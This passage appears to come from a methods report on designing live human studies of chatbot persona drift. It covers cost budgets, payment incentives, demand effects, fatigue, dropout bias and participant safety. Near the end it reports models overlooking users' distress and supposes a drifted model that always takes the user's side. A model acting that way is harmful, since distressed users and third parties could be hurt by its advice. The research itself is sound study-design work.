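Participants who speak instead of typing can't paste in a chatbot's answer, but they could still read one aloud. Video would let a researcher notice someone reading from another screen. No one seems to have measured how often either method catches AI help in long conversations, and both could change what people say. Spoken messages may also be longer than typed ones, so the simulated partner would have to imitate speech.

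Because a few people account for most of the AI use, it makes sense to check participants before the long session. A short paid intake that records their typing would do this, and an odd question can help. For example, Xu and Malkin asked people whom they would like to have dinner with, and 16 of the 46 suspected AI users named a scientist, compared with one of the other 153 participants.

### What a session costs

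The total cost of a study is

(1 + *f*) × [*N*(*wh* + *b*) + *S* + *D*] + *M* + *C*

where *N* is the number of people who finish, *w* is the hourly pay, *h* is the time in hours and *b* is any bonus. *S* is the pay for screening, and *D* is the pay for people who drop out and whom the team has to replace. *M* is the cost of staff to monitor the sessions, *C* is the cost of running the models, and *f* is the platform's fee. Prolific's *What is your pricing?* gives a fee of one-third of participants' pay for universities and non-profits and 42.857% for companies. The fee also applies to bonuses, and some customers pay VAT on it. Existing filters and representative samples cost nothing extra.

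The costs below are calculated from published rates. PRISM-X paid participants £12 an hour for an average of 52 minutes, which is £10.40 per person, or £5,512 for all 530. Today's university fee would raise the total to about £7,349.

Akbulut and colleagues paid participants $20 an hour for a 26-minute intake and five sessions that averaged 26 minutes each. Each person who finished received $52 for 2.6 hours and a $4 bonus, or $56 in total. The fee, at today's company rate, would raise the cost per person to $80.

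Dropouts raise the cost further. In the same study, 1,381 people completed the intake and 999 completed all five sessions. Paying the other 382 for their intakes adds $3.31 per finisher. Of 382 dropouts, 108 also completed one to four sessions, which adds another $0.94 to $3.75 per finisher. Each finisher therefore cost roughly $60 to $63 in participants' pay, or $86 to $90 with the fee.

The two-hour study with 30 people needs 60 hours of conversation. Prolific requires at least $8 an hour and recommends at least $12.

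| Hourly pay | Pay for 30 people | With university fee | With company fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| $8 (minimum) | $480 | $640 | $686 |
| $12 (recommended minimum) | $720 | $960 | $1,029 |
| $20 (as in Akbulut and colleagues) | $1,200 | $1,600 | $1,714 |

Paying exactly the minimum is risky because Prolific calculates the hourly rate from the median time people actually take. If a $16 session typically lasts 140 minutes instead of 120, the rate falls from $8 to $6.86 an hour. Prolific also warns that the minimum may be too low for people to engage well with a demanding study.

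The full budget below also assumes that participants earn $12 an hour and spend half an hour on the profile, instructions and debriefing. It assumes that six people drop out, after an hour on average, and that one staff member, paid $40 an hour, monitors three sessions at a time.

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| 30 people for 2.5 hours | $900 |
| Screening 100 people for three minutes each | $60 |
| Six dropouts for one hour each | $72 |
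| University fee on the items above | $344 |
| 27 hours of monitoring | $1,080 |
| Model use | $50 |
| **Total** | **$2,506** |

Model use is cheap, even though the target model has to reread the whole conversation before each reply. At 200 words per turn, it reads about 220,000 tokens over a 40-turn conversation. At an assumed $1 per million tokens, all 30 conversations would cost about $7. The twins, checkpoints and model judges might bring the total to $50. A team that hosts the model itself would probably pay more, because the machine has to keep running while people type.

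Monitoring is the largest cost, so the total rises more slowly than pay. Raising hourly pay by 67%, from $12 to $20, would add about $917, or 37%, to the total. An extra half-hour for all 30 people would cost $240 before monitoring, the same as adding six people.

### Paying by time, by session or on completion

Participants paid by the minute have no reason to rush and can leave early with what they have earned. But they also have a reason to keep talking after they run out of things to say.

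Prolific pays everyone the same base reward, however long they take. If the session ends after 40 turns, participants can get paid fastest by sending short messages. If it ends after two hours, they can type slowly or leave the chat idle. Either habit would affect the drift curve, because it changes how much text the model processes in a session. A team should therefore fix the length in minutes and record how long each person is inactive.

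Paying extra for completion may keep people in the study. Kirk and colleagues paid bonuses for completed weeks and let participants miss one session a week. Of those who began the conversations, 91.2% reached the last day. Akbulut and colleagues paid a $4 bonus and kept about 90% of the people who completed the first session. Neither study had a comparison group without a bonus, so it isn't clear how much the bonuses helped.

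A large completion payment gives people a reason to stay even if the conversation has upset them. Prolific doesn't charge researchers for people who leave partway through, so those people may get nothing unless the team arranges to pay them. If a two-hour session pays $24 only on completion, someone who stops after 90 minutes loses the $18 they have earned. The team could instead pay $5 for each half-hour and $4 for finishing, so the same person would keep $15. On Prolific, the team might be able to do this by posting the session as four half-hour studies, with each one after the first open only to people who have completed the one before.

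Researchers could also refuse to pay people who use AI, but this threat is weak at present. Sehgal and colleagues confirmed 60 AI-assisted submissions where the study's instructions had banned AI and the researchers had decided whether to pay. The researchers approved and paid for all 60. Stricter enforcement would deny some honest participants their pay, because methods for detecting AI use make mistakes. Xu and Malkin paid everyone and told participants that admitting to AI use wouldn't affect their pay. Doing the same in a live session would give people less reason to lie, and the researchers could still leave suspect messages out of the analysis.

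## How do instructions change what participants say?

Even participants who type every message themselves may write what the researchers asked for or seem to want. This matters more in a drift study than in most experiments, because the participant's messages are a likely cause of the drift. If researchers tell people to confide in the target model and the model becomes warmer, they learn how it responds to people who confide, but not whether people would have confided without being told to.

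### The good subject

Orne (1962), in *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment*, describes asking people to do five push-ups. Acquaintances who were asked as a favor typically wanted to know why, while people who had first agreed to take part in an experiment asked where to do them.

In a longer test, participants added random digits from a stack of about 2,000 sheets, with 224 sums on each. The experimenter gave up before they did, after five and a half hours. In another version, a card told participants to tear up each finished sheet and start the next, and they still tended to continue for several hours. Afterwards they explained the task as an endurance test or something similar. The trials were informal, with three or four people per group, but they suggest that someone in a live session will talk about nearly anything for nearly as long as the researchers ask.

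Orne thought participants also want the experiment to succeed. They look for its hypothesis and act in ways that support it, largely without realizing it. Clues to the hypothesis can come from the recruitment notice, the room, the experimenter's manner or the procedure.

He tested this by imitating a sensory deprivation experiment without the deprivation. People sat alone for four hours in a well-lit room with comfortable chairs, ice water and a sandwich. One group had a red panic button, while the other had no button and knew it was a control group. The groups differed in the predicted direction on 13 of 14 measures, but only six differences were significant, even at a lenient 10% level.

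In a live session, a warning about distressing subjects and a prominent stop button may similarly suggest to participants that the conversation is supposed to become intense. Researchers can't leave out such protections, but they can make them identical for every group so they don't explain a difference between groups.

*Experimenter demand effects in economic experiments* (Zizzo, 2009) defines these effects as changes in behavior due to cues about what behavior is appropriate. They can be social, as when a participant wants the researcher's approval, or purely cognitive, as when a participant is only trying to work out what the task is. A participant who doesn't care what the researcher thinks may still decide that a question about pasta doesn't belong in a study of emotional support.

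Zizzo argues that demand effects are usually a problem only when they push results toward the researchers' prediction. If researchers expect people to cause as much drift as simulated partners did, a notice with the question "Does AI change its personality?" encourages participants to provoke a change. The description "A study of long conversations with AI" is just as accurate and reveals much less about what the researchers expect. If a notice encouraged practical questions and the model drifted anyway, the finding would be stronger, because the notice would have steered participants away from the predicted result.

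### Hints and orders

Recent evidence on demand effects is fairly reassuring. In *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026) review tests from experimental economics and conclude that these effects probably have a limited impact and that good design is normally enough to deal with them. In *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments*, 2,254 participants received explicit cues about what the researchers expected. The cues had no detectable effect, including in a game where one person decides how much money to share.

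But those studies concern hints about a hypothesis. A person told to discuss their feelings doesn't have to guess anything and will probably do it. Hints also have less room to work in a game about sharing money than in two hours of open conversation, and nobody seems to have tested them in conversations that long. For drift studies, the topic instructions are probably a larger problem than the hints.

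### What three studies asked people to do

| Study | Who chose the subject | Who wrote the opening message | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM-X | The participant, within a broad theme in three of four rounds | The participant | At least two minutes |
| Fang and colleagues | The participant in one group, the researchers in two | The participant in one group, the researchers in two | At least five minutes |
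| Akbulut and colleagues | The researchers | The target model | 15–20 minutes |

In PRISM-X, Kirk and colleagues mostly told participants what to talk about but not how. For the round on values, they suggested subjects such as work, religion or family. The last round's instruction was "Ask, request or talk to the model about your emotional wellbeing," and they suggested discussing feelings, managing stress or sharing good experiences. A participant could follow it by describing a divorce or asking for a breathing exercise.

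Participants also had to talk with each of the four models enough to form an opinion. A person comparing chatbots may write test questions, which could differ greatly from what the same person would write when upset.

The simulated twins received the same topic instructions. Twins that held their own conversations predicted people's rankings somewhat better in the values and wellbeing rounds than in the open round. Twins that only read the human transcripts did about equally well on every topic. Narrower instructions may explain this difference by making the twins' conversations more like the human ones. If so, a matched comparison will overstate the simulator's accuracy when the instructions are narrow.

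Fang and colleagues controlled the opening more tightly. In the personal and non-personal groups, participants received a prompt each day and began by repeating it to ChatGPT. One personal prompt was a request for help reflecting on what the user was most grateful for, and one non-personal prompt was a request for ideas to reduce waste at home. Users wrote more emotionally in the personal conversations, and the model tended to respond emotionally too. Both sides showed less emotion in the non-personal conversations, where the model gave practical information and helped users develop skills.

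This is the same broad contrast that Lu and colleagues found with simulated partners. But the researchers wrote the first message in these conversations. If the latest message largely sets the model's position, the first reply shows how the model responds to the researchers' text, regardless of who pastes it in. Anyone scoring these transcripts for drift should look separately at the later turns, when participants wrote their own messages and could change the subject.

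The group labels can also mislead. On at least four of the 28 days, the non-personal prompt had the model play a debate opponent, an audience member, a used-car seller or a colleague who misses deadlines. A judge would find the model far from its assistant persona on those days, because the researchers had asked it to play another role. Another non-personal prompt was about whether to confront a noisy neighbor, which is a very personal question for some people.

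The minimum session length seems to have determined how long many people talked. The button for leaving the daily task appeared after five minutes, and conversations averaged 4.9 minutes a day in the non-personal group, 5.1 in the personal group, and 6.0 among people who could choose any subject. Fang and colleagues also excluded participants who averaged fewer than ten messages per session. The transcripts therefore can't show when people would have stopped on their own, and by turn 15 a participant may be writing mainly to fill the time.

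Akbulut and colleagues had the target model open each session with a relationship topic, such as setting boundaries or repairing a strained relationship. The participant then guided the conversation, but the model had instructions to keep it on topic. Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge that people who chose to use a chatbot would pick their own topics and guide the conversation more freely. This setup discourages the practical detours that tend to bring a model back to its assistant persona. But the instruction to stay on topic may itself reduce drift, so it is hard to say which way the setup would bias a drift curve.

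### Speaking as oneself or playing a role

In all three studies, people spoke as themselves. Researchers can instead give each participant a character sheet that describes the person they will play and why that person is talking with the model. Everyone then brings a comparable problem, and nobody has to reveal a private one. Medical schools have long used trained actors as patients for similar reasons, and some medical AI research has adopted the method.

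Untrained people keep many of their ordinary habits when they play a role. In the medical study by Bean and colleagues, participants had the facts of their case in front of them, but many left some out of their first message. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, the people who played customers were much less polite than GPT-4o was with the same instructions.

Participants who are told to play a role lose their personal stake in the conversation and can't rely on knowledge of their own lives. Someone acting out chest pain isn't afraid of the answer. When asked how long they have felt lonely, a lonely user remembers, but a role-player has to invent an answer, which may well come from the same stock picture of loneliness that a simulated partner would use.

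Orne's work on hypnosis shows how convincingly people can act out a state they aren't in. He told people who could not enter hypnosis to pretend to be hypnotized, and sent them to an experimenter who didn't know which subjects were pretending. They deceived even well-trained hypnotists. A rater may likewise find a role-player's distress entirely believable, but that wouldn't show that distressed people write that way.

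A shared character sheet also weakens the comparison with a simulator. Let *R* be the fall in the persona score with real users in the situation that the sheet describes, and let *s* be the extra fall that the sheet causes because it is unrealistic. The role-player and the simulator add errors of their own, *a* and *b*:

fall with role-players = *R* + *s* + *a*

fall with simulators = *R* + *s* + *b*

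The difference between the two results is *b* − *a*, because the sheet's shared effect, *s*, cancels out. Suppose the sheet says to mention loneliness in every message. If the real drift, *R*, is 8 points, *s* is 12, *a* is 0 and *b* is 1, the score falls by 20 points with role-players and 21 with simulators. The results differ by only one point, but both exaggerate the drift by a factor of at least 2.5. In practice, a simulator may follow the sheet more literally than a person does, and then the difference would include part of *s*, but not all of it.

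In the Assistant Axis study, the prompt for simulated partners includes the aim of evoking interesting behavior. A person given that prompt would know nearly everything that a demand effect requires. Agreement between that person and a simulated partner would usefully show that the simulator acts out the prompt much as a person would, but it would reveal little about ordinary users.

Role-play is more useful when the study also includes a group of people who speak as themselves. If the score falls by 8 points with that group, 20 with role-players and 21 with simulators, the sheet is probably the cause, and a better simulator won't help. If the drops are instead 8, 9 and 21 points, the simulator is the problem.

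### Free conversation may never get there

Researchers could avoid all this by telling people to talk about whatever they like, but many would then ask about holidays and spreadsheets. If one free conversation in ten turned to the participant's worries, a team that wanted 30 such conversations would need to run about 300 sessions.

Directing participants solves that problem but partly determines the study's result. An instruction such as "Tell the model how you feel and ask whether it cares about you" practically requires a message that could move the model away from its assistant persona. "Talk about something that is worrying you" is less directive, since it sets the subject but lets participants decide how much to disclose and whether to treat the model as a friend or an adviser. A menu of subjects is less directive still, and participants' choices show which subjects they take up willingly.

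The best option is probably to recruit people who already confide in a chatbot and let them talk freely. More of their conversations should turn to personal matters without instructions, though some participants will still talk about impersonal topics such as spreadsheets.

### Randomizing the wording

A team can measure how much the instructions matter by assigning participants at random to different ones, with one group given a free choice. The recruitment notice, pay, session length and everything else should stay the same, and each participant's simulated twin should receive the same wording as the participant.

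The table below gives an invented example of the average fall in persona score (0 to 100) between turn 1 and turn 40.

| Instruction | Fall with people | Fall with twins | Extra fall with twins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talk about anything you like | 5 | 14 | 9 |
| Talk about something on your mind | 10 | 17 | 7 |
| Tell the model about a problem and how it makes you feel | 19 | 23 | 4 |
| Ask the model what it really is, and press it if it seems evasive | 22 | 24 | 2 |
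| Average | 14 | 19.5 | 5.5 |

The twins exaggerate the drift by 5.5 points on average. Changing the instruction moves the human result by as much as 17 points, about three times as much. A team that used only the first wording would find that the twins nearly tripled the drift. If it used only the last, it would find a gap of 2 points, within an equivalence margin of 5, and with enough sessions could conclude that the twins were good substitutes for people.

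Comparing a simulation with a live study that used different instructions is even more misleading. Suppose an earlier simulation let its twins talk about anything and reported a fall of 14 points, while a new live study asks people to describe a problem and their feelings and finds a fall of 19. People would seem to cause more drift than simulators, even though the twins caused more drift than people did under each of the four instructions.

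Researchers should therefore report drift separately for each wording. The average of 5.5 describes an equal mix of the four instructions, which no population of users matches. The free-choice row is the closest to ordinary use. The other rows show what the model does when a conversation goes the way the instruction describes, which still matters to developers because some users will take it there.

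With only 30 participants, four wordings would leave seven or eight people in each group. A small study would do better with two wordings, one that gives participants a free choice and one that repeats the instruction from the original simulation.

### Asking what participants thought

After the session, researchers should ask each participant what they think the study was about. Orne recommends starting with that general question, encouraging a guess from anyone who says they don't know, and leaving specific questions until much later. The interviewer should not know how the conversation went.

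Participants may hide what they guessed about the study. Orne describes a "pact of ignorance" in which the participant doesn't want to spoil the data and the researcher doesn't want to lose it. Paid participants may also worry that their answer will affect their pay, so the team should tell them beforehand that it won't.

If the model drifts further with participants who guessed that the study was about changes in its personality, they may have provoked the drift, or they may have guessed correctly because they saw it happen. Orne's solution is to show the study materials to other people from the same pool, who never have the conversation, and ask them what the researchers hope to find. If most of them say "that the AI gets too friendly," the team can rewrite the notice before paying for any live sessions.

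Researchers can also plant hints on purpose. *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand* (2017) does this with eleven standard laboratory games and about 19,000 participants. In a live study, the team might tell one group that it expects the model to become more personal, another that it expects no change, and a third nothing. If scores in those groups fell by 13, 9 and 11 points, unintended hints would probably account for no more than about 2 points in either direction, as long as they were weaker than the planted ones. Orne suspected that very obvious hints can backfire because people overcompensate in trying to be honest. If the group told that the team expected more drift produced less of it, the estimated range would not be trustworthy.

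This helps later researchers only if they can see what participants saw. In *Low Hopes, High Expectations*, Klein, Doyen and colleagues found that the method sections of published experiments usually contain very little information about what could have shaped participants' expectations. A drift study should publish its recruitment notice, topic instructions, length rule and character sheets word for word, along with the prompts for its simulated partners.

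## What do fatigue, habituation and dropout do to the measurements?

Participants change during a study even when their instructions stay the same. They get tired over two hours and get used to talking with the model over several weeks (habituation), and some drop out (attrition). Any of these can change the shape of a drift curve, even if the target model would have answered the same messages the same way throughout.

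As fatigue builds up within a session, messages get shorter, replies take longer, and the participant raises fewer new subjects. A night's sleep should undo most of the fatigue. Habituation carries over from one session to the next, so it is easiest to detect in the first few minutes of each session, when people are rested. A habituated participant may skip the greeting and stop asking what the model thinks. When someone drops out, their transcript ends, and the averages for later turns cover fewer people.

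These signs are easy to misread. A long pause may mean the participant is reading a long reply, and a three-word message may answer a yes-or-no question. Recording when typing begins and comparing messages that answer similar questions helps.

Simulated partners don't show fatigue, habituation or dropout unless researchers build them in. A simulator's next message depends on its prompt and the text so far, and it has no body to tire. If each session starts with an empty context, it can't get used to the model across sessions. Its messages may change as its instructions lose influence, but there is little reason to expect that change to resemble human fatigue. It leaves the conversation only when its prompt allows it to.

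### How soon do people tire?

Few studies seem to have measured fatigue in long text conversations with a language model. The most direct report comes from the pilot for *How Does Conversation Length Impact User's Satisfaction?* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2024), which compared a GPT-4 chatbot that answered at once with one that first asked follow-up questions. In four pilot sessions, ten or more follow-ups per question easily pushed the study past an hour and a half and tired the participants, so the researchers used at most seven.

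In the main study, each person put three questions to a chatbot that asked follow-up questions and three to one that didn't. Ten follow-ups per question would have required at least 30 replies, plus a questionnaire after each answer. The hypothetical two-hour session with 40 turns could well be as tiring, though people may find it easier to talk about their own concerns than to answer a chatbot's questions. Huang and colleagues didn't measure the tiredness or compare early messages with late ones. Some of the 24 participants in the main study found the longer conversations more engaging, while others found them repetitive.

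*RecalibrateGPT* (Wani, 2026) asked 12 people who used chatbots at least five days a week to describe their frustrations, and sorted their answers into four kinds of fatigue: retyping instructions, rereading to find the useful part, being unable to choose, and struggling with a conversation that had lost direction. Twelve people's recollections can't show how common such fatigue is or when it begins. But one participant wrote, "I kept retyping the same constraints because the answer drifted." Fatigue may therefore be an effect of drift as well as a cause, so finding a tired participant and a changed model at turn 40 doesn't show which change came first.

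People can also run out of things to say long before they are tired. *Neural Generation Meets Real People* (Paranjape, See and colleagues, 2020) describes Chirpy Cardinal, a chatbot for users of Amazon's voice assistant Alexa. It repeatedly asked users to name things, such as a place they would love to visit, and many could not think of an answer. The paper calls this decision fatigue, although half of the conversations lasted less than about two and a quarter minutes. Users named something new more often when the chatbot made a remark before its question (32.8% of turns) than when it only asked the question (26.4%).

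Messages also don't always get shorter. In *Discourse Behavior of Older Adults Interacting With a Dialogue Agent* (2019), nine older adults gave longer answers on average, both from turn to turn and from session to session. The trend was strong for five of them and not significant for the rest. Answers grew longer on medium and hard topics, with no significant change on easy ones. Researchers therefore have to measure tiredness in their own sessions rather than assume that a late message comes from a tired person.

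### Getting used to the model

The clearest figures on habituation come from the month-long trial in which Kirk and colleagues steered Llama to be warm or cold. Participants found the warm versions more engaging, but the gap shrank from 11 points to 4 as ratings of the warm versions fell by 0.17 points per session and ratings of the cold ones rose by 0.19. Over the 19 steps from the first session to the twentieth, that amounts to a fall of 3.2 points and a rise of 3.6, so slightly more than half of the narrowing came from higher ratings of the cold versions.

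If the steering kept the persona constant, as Kirk and colleagues intended, all of this change was in the participants. A drift study that relied on their ratings could have reported that the warm model was becoming less charming when its behavior had stayed the same. Participants' ratings are useful for studying the participants, but persona scores need to be based on what the model wrote.

Over the month, participants' feeling of being understood by the model fell by 1.7 points a week, while their sadness at the end of the week's conversations rose by 1.9 points a week. Emotional conversations began 2.6 points more engaging than policy ones, but this advantage shrank by 0.22 points per session, so it would have disappeared after about 12 more sessions. Participants chose their topics from a menu of 25. If they started with the ones they cared about most, some of the apparent habituation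 may be due to weaker topics in later sessions.

In the five-day study by Akbulut and colleagues, repetition raised participants' ratings of closeness to the model by 0.15 points per session; the average rating was about 4.2. Participants also said their conversations became deeper and more intimate. This fits the rise in the number of personal disclosures in their messages.

The two trials can be reconciled because participants' enjoyment and openness can change in different directions. In the month-long trial, people who discussed emotional subjects were more comfortable sharing personal thoughts than those who discussed policy, and this gap grew from 4.2 points in the first week to 9.3 in the fourth. Participants might therefore say more as they habituate, rather than less.

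Topic order could explain part of the rise that Akbulut and colleagues found. Their list of daily topics begins with ideals for a future relationship, and the third topic is boundaries with a particular person in the participant's life. If participants discussed the topics in that order, later sessions called for more personal answers anyway.

### A blander user or a blander model?

By turn 40, the target model has far more text in its context than at turn 1. The participant is also more tired and has probably used up the best subjects. A drift curve plotted by turn number combines the effects of all these changes. In the Assistant Axis study, the model's position depended largely on the latest user message, so a model may sound blander late in a session only because the user's messages have become blander.

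Chirpy Cardinal's code contained a link of this kind. If a user who was exchanging opinions with it replied in fewer than four words and didn't express agreement, the software treated this as a loss of interest and passed the conversation to another component. A language model has no such rule, but it may well respond similarly when a user goes from writing long paragraphs about a divorce to writing "yeah, maybe."

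Fatigue can hide drift or make it look larger, depending on the persona. Suppose the study concerns the default assistant, and confiding messages have drawn the model away from it. A tired participant who confides less and asks for a quick list of tips will bring the model back, which hides the drift. If the study instead concerns an assigned character who is warm and talkative, the same terse requests give the model fewer chances to be warm, and the character seems to fade. A simulated partner that writes as much at turn 40 as at turn 1 would cause neither effect, so the tiring participant's drift curve would be flatter than the simulated one in the first case and steeper in the second.

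Adjusting the scores for the length or content of the participant's messages only partly solves the problem. If the model became dull first and bored the participant, the drift caused the short messages, and the adjustment would remove some of the drift that the study is meant to measure.

### Separating the user from the model

Breaks are the simplest way to change the participant without changing the model. Halfway through the session, a randomly chosen half of the participants rest for 15 minutes while the others continue. The saved conversation doesn't change during the break, so if the model's replies then differ between the two groups, the difference has to come from what the participants type. Fatigue may not explain all of it, though, because a break also gives people time to think or lose interest in the subject.

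People pace themselves and wind down near the end of a session, with thanks and goodbyes. Randomizing the session length shows how much this affects the scores. If half of the participants know that they have one hour and half know that they have two, the first group winds down around turn 20 and the second around turn 40. Researchers can then compare the groups at turn 20, when only the first is winding down.

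Researchers should also vary the order of topics between participants. Half could discuss a worry first and plans for a trip second, and the other half could do the reverse. Each topic then comes up both early in the conversation, when participants are rested, and late, when they are tired.

This allows a more precise test. Suppose everyone changes topic at turn 38. The first message on the new topic makes sense on its own, so researchers can send it to a fresh copy of the model that hasn't seen the conversation. They can also take a message that a rested participant wrote when starting a session on the same topic, and add it to a copy of the long conversation. The table gives invented average scores for the model's replies, where 100 is the ordinary assistant.

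| Target model | Message from a rested participant | Message from a tired participant |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh copy | 90 | 94 |
| Copy with 37 earlier turns | 74 | 82 |

In the session itself, the score would seem to fall by 8 points, from 90 with a rested participant and a fresh model to 82 with a tired participant and a long conversation. When the messages come from rested participants in both cases, the score falls by 16 points, so tiredness has hidden half of the drift. Subtracting a fixed allowance for fatigue wouldn't work, because tired messages raise the score by 4 points with a fresh model and by 8 with the long conversation.

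The test replaces only the last message, so the long conversation still contains everything else the participant wrote while getting tired. The test also covers only one reply. To see what happens after that, researchers could give half of the participants a fresh model at turn 38, let the others continue with the old one, and score the next ten turns. They should tell participants in advance that the model may lose its memory, because an unexplained lapse could itself change how they write.

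Making a simulated partner's messages shorten over a session, as tired people's do, would help explain a gap between human and simulated drift curves. Researchers could measure this shortening in one set of live sessions, impose the same schedule on the simulator, and compare the results with those from a second set of people. If the gap closes, the simulator's steady message length probably caused much of it. Telling the simulator that it is tired seems less promising, since it may mention fatigue without writing shorter messages.

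### Who is left at the end?

Akbulut and colleagues report a dropout rate of 9.75%, the share of people who completed the first session but not all five, which leaves out the many who quit before completing the first.

| Stage | People remaining | Lost since the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the intake survey | 1,381 | – |
| Started the first session | 1,147 | 234, including 82 whom the researchers excluded for inattention |
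| Completed the first session | 1,107 | 40 |
| Completed all five sessions | 999 | 108 |

The loss is 28% when counted from the intake. The early losses matter most for whom the results describe, because people willing to discuss their relationships with an AI for five days may differ from those who lost interest after a survey. The later losses can also distort the change from session to session. Akbulut and colleagues analyzed only people who had completed every session, so the rise in closeness can't come from participants who felt less close dropping out of the average. But it may be steeper than the rise among everyone who began, if people who felt no closer to the model were more likely to leave.

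Dropout rates did not differ significantly between the three groups. That is reassuring, but the groups could still have lost people for different reasons, for example if one model bored its users and another upset them.

Attendance rules also affect the dropout rate. Each session in that study was open for 22 hours, and anyone who missed one was removed, so a participant who was happy with the study could be lost because of one busy day. The month-long trial, which allowed one missed session a week, lost about 9% of the people who began. But only 78.6% completed every session, so under the stricter rule it would have lost at least a fifth.

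In a single long sitting, people seem more likely to leave because of the conversation itself. Suppose 100 conversations all start with a persona score of 8 out of 10. By turn 15, 50 of them would still be at 8 and the other 50 would have fallen to 4, for an average of 6.0. But people find the changed model unpleasant, and 40 of the 50 falling conversations end early. The average of those that remain is

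(50 × 8 + 10 × 4) / 60 = 7.3

The curve shows a fall of 0.7 points, but the full group would have fallen by 2. Comparing each remaining conversation with its own starting score doesn't help, because all the conversations started at 8. If 40 of the steady conversations had ended instead, perhaps because those users already had what they wanted, the average would be 4.7 and the curve would exaggerate the drift. If 20 of each kind had ended, the average would still be 6.0.

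In general, the error is

average of the remaining conversations − average of all = Cov(*Y*, *S*) / P(*S* = 1)

where *Y* is the score a conversation has or would have had at that turn, and *S* is 1 if the conversation gets that far and 0 if it doesn't. Cov is the covariance, which measures how far the two go together, and P is the proportion of conversations that get that far. In the example, the error is 0.8 / 0.6, or 1.3 points. When leaving has nothing to do with the score, the covariance is zero, and the early endings only make the average less precise.

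The curves in The Assistant Axis, by Lu and colleagues, also average only the conversations still running at each turn, and leave out turns that fewer than ten conversations reached. This does little harm if nearly all the conversations ran to 15 turns or ended for unrelated reasons, but it matters if partners stopped because the model had become strange or had answered everything well. The risk is probably small with simulated partners instructed to keep going. Which figure to use also depends on the question. A developer who wants to know what users see at turn 15 needs the 7.3, because nobody sees the replies in a conversation that has ended, while a researcher who wants to know what 15 turns do to the model needs the 6.0.

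Dropout can create a false difference even in a matched comparison. Suppose the model drifts as much with simulated twins as with people, but in different person-twin pairs. If each twin stops when its person does, the 60 remaining human conversations average 7.3 and their twins' conversations average 6.0, so the twins seem to exaggerate the drift by 1.3 points. Matching the lengths doesn't prevent this, because people leave when the model drifts with them, and their twins then stop whether or not the model has drifted with them too.

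Researchers can reduce the problem by asking everyone who leaves for a one-line reason, and by using the scores from before they left. If the falling conversations had already dropped to 6 by turn 10, researchers would see that only one in five conversations at that score continued. They could then count each of the ten that continued five times, which gives (50 × 8 + 50 × 4) / 100, or 6.0. Kirk and colleagues used this method, called inverse probability weighting, as one of their checks, and their results held up. It works only if the ten conversations that continued resemble the 40 that ended early.

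Without good earlier scores, researchers can still calculate the range in which the full average must lie. If all 40 missing scores were 0, the average would be 4.4, and if all were 10, it would be 8.4. That range is too wide to show whether the persona drifted. If only four scores were missing, the range would be 0.4 points wide.

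## How are participants protected in emotionally intense conversations?

Emotional disclosure is one of the things that moved models away from their assistant persona in simulated tests. Researchers would therefore learn the most from live sessions in which participants are most likely to get upset, when the model may be least able to help them. A team could avoid this risk by limiting conversations to tasks such as recipes and spreadsheets, but it would probably find little drift. Ending a session early may be best for the participant, although it leaves a gap in the drift curve.

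Researchers have less justification for exposing participants to harm in a drift study than in a clinical trial, where patients may get better. Participants in a drift study are paid and may enjoy the conversation, but they have little else to gain.

### What can go wrong

Two hours of talk about a bereavement or a failing marriage can leave someone feeling worse. A friend would probably notice and change the subject, but a model may not. Fang and colleagues used GPT-4o to label ChatGPT's messages in their month-long study. In the voice chats, it flagged 3% to 4% of messages for overlooking a user's distress and not suggesting that they contact another person. It also flagged 14% of the more expressive voice's messages for ignoring users' boundaries, compared with 3% for text, though this may only reflect the voice chatbot interrupting people. Some of these labels are surely wrong, but a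 research team still shouldn't rely on the target model to detect a crisis.

Bad advice can cause harm after the session ends. In the last of the five sessions run by Akbulut and colleagues, participants planned a difficult conversation with someone in their life. Their willingness to act on the model's advice had risen slightly, by 0.08 points per session on a seven-point scale. If a model has drifted into always taking the user's side, its advice may hurt a partner or parent who never agreed to be in a study.

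Participants may also turn away from other people. After five days in one study, those in two of the three groups were less comfortable asking acquaintances, friends or experts for advice. Everyone in the study talked with a chatbot, so it isn't certain that the conversations caused the change.

Raters and model judges read the transcripts, and researchers in a drift study may copy a conversation and keep questioning the model long after the participant has left. Someone who agreed to "a chat with an AI" may not expect researchers to be testing a model six months later with details of their divorce still in its context. The consent form needs to explain these uses and name any outside company whose model will process the text.

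In the study by Fang and colleagues, OpenAI staff removed identifying details from the text and audio before sending them to researchers at MIT. But removing names only partly protects participants, because someone who describes a rare illness and a dispute with their employer may still be recognizable.

Akbulut and colleagues told participants that they would permanently delete the data from their servers once their analyses were complete. This protects people who talked about their relationships, but it also means that nobody can count on using those transcripts in a later study of drift. Researchers who want to keep conversations for reuse should ask participants for permission at the start, and again after the session, when participants know what they have said.

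### Four weeks and a goodbye

Kirk and colleagues had more reason than most researchers to worry about attachment, because they had steered some models to seek a relationship with the user. The UK AI Security Institute approved the research through its Responsible Research Process, as did the Oxford Internet Institute's research ethics committee. All participants gave informed consent. During every conversation they could press a "Report Harm" button, which ended the session and alerted the researchers. Each week they received a debriefing with educational material related to their topics. At the end, the researchers explained the study's aims and gave them resources on relationships between people and AI.

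Participants pressed the button only for technical problems, and 93.2% agreed that they had enjoyed the study. That is a good record for nearly 2,000 people and more than 37,000 conversations. But the button protects participants only if they recognize the harm, and someone who is becoming dependent on a chatbot may think the conversations are going very well.

The researchers also measured distress that the button did not capture. Each week, participants rated their agreement with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week." Agreement, which the researchers call separation distress, was 6 points higher on a 100-point scale with the warm versions than with the cold ones. It rose over the month with every version because of higher ratings in the final week.

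"Finished this week" meant a break until Monday in the first three weeks, but a permanent end in the fourth. The late rise may therefore reflect the approaching loss more than a steadily growing attachment. Either way, a team that checks on participants only halfway through would miss its peak.

After the last session, Kirk and colleagues told participants that the servers would shut down and offered them a chance to say goodbye to their AI. Although saying goodbye took extra time and pay was fixed, 44% did so. Their separation distress averaged 65.6 points, compared with 35.9 among those who left without saying goodbye. The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high after a month as after a single session, though the researchers had not assigned people to the two studies at random.

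With four of the five versions of the AI, only 2.0% to 3.5% of people felt more negative toward it after saying goodbye. With the coldest version, 15.8% did. A formal reply can hurt someone who makes the effort to say goodbye, so a distant model is not necessarily the safe choice for a sensitive study.

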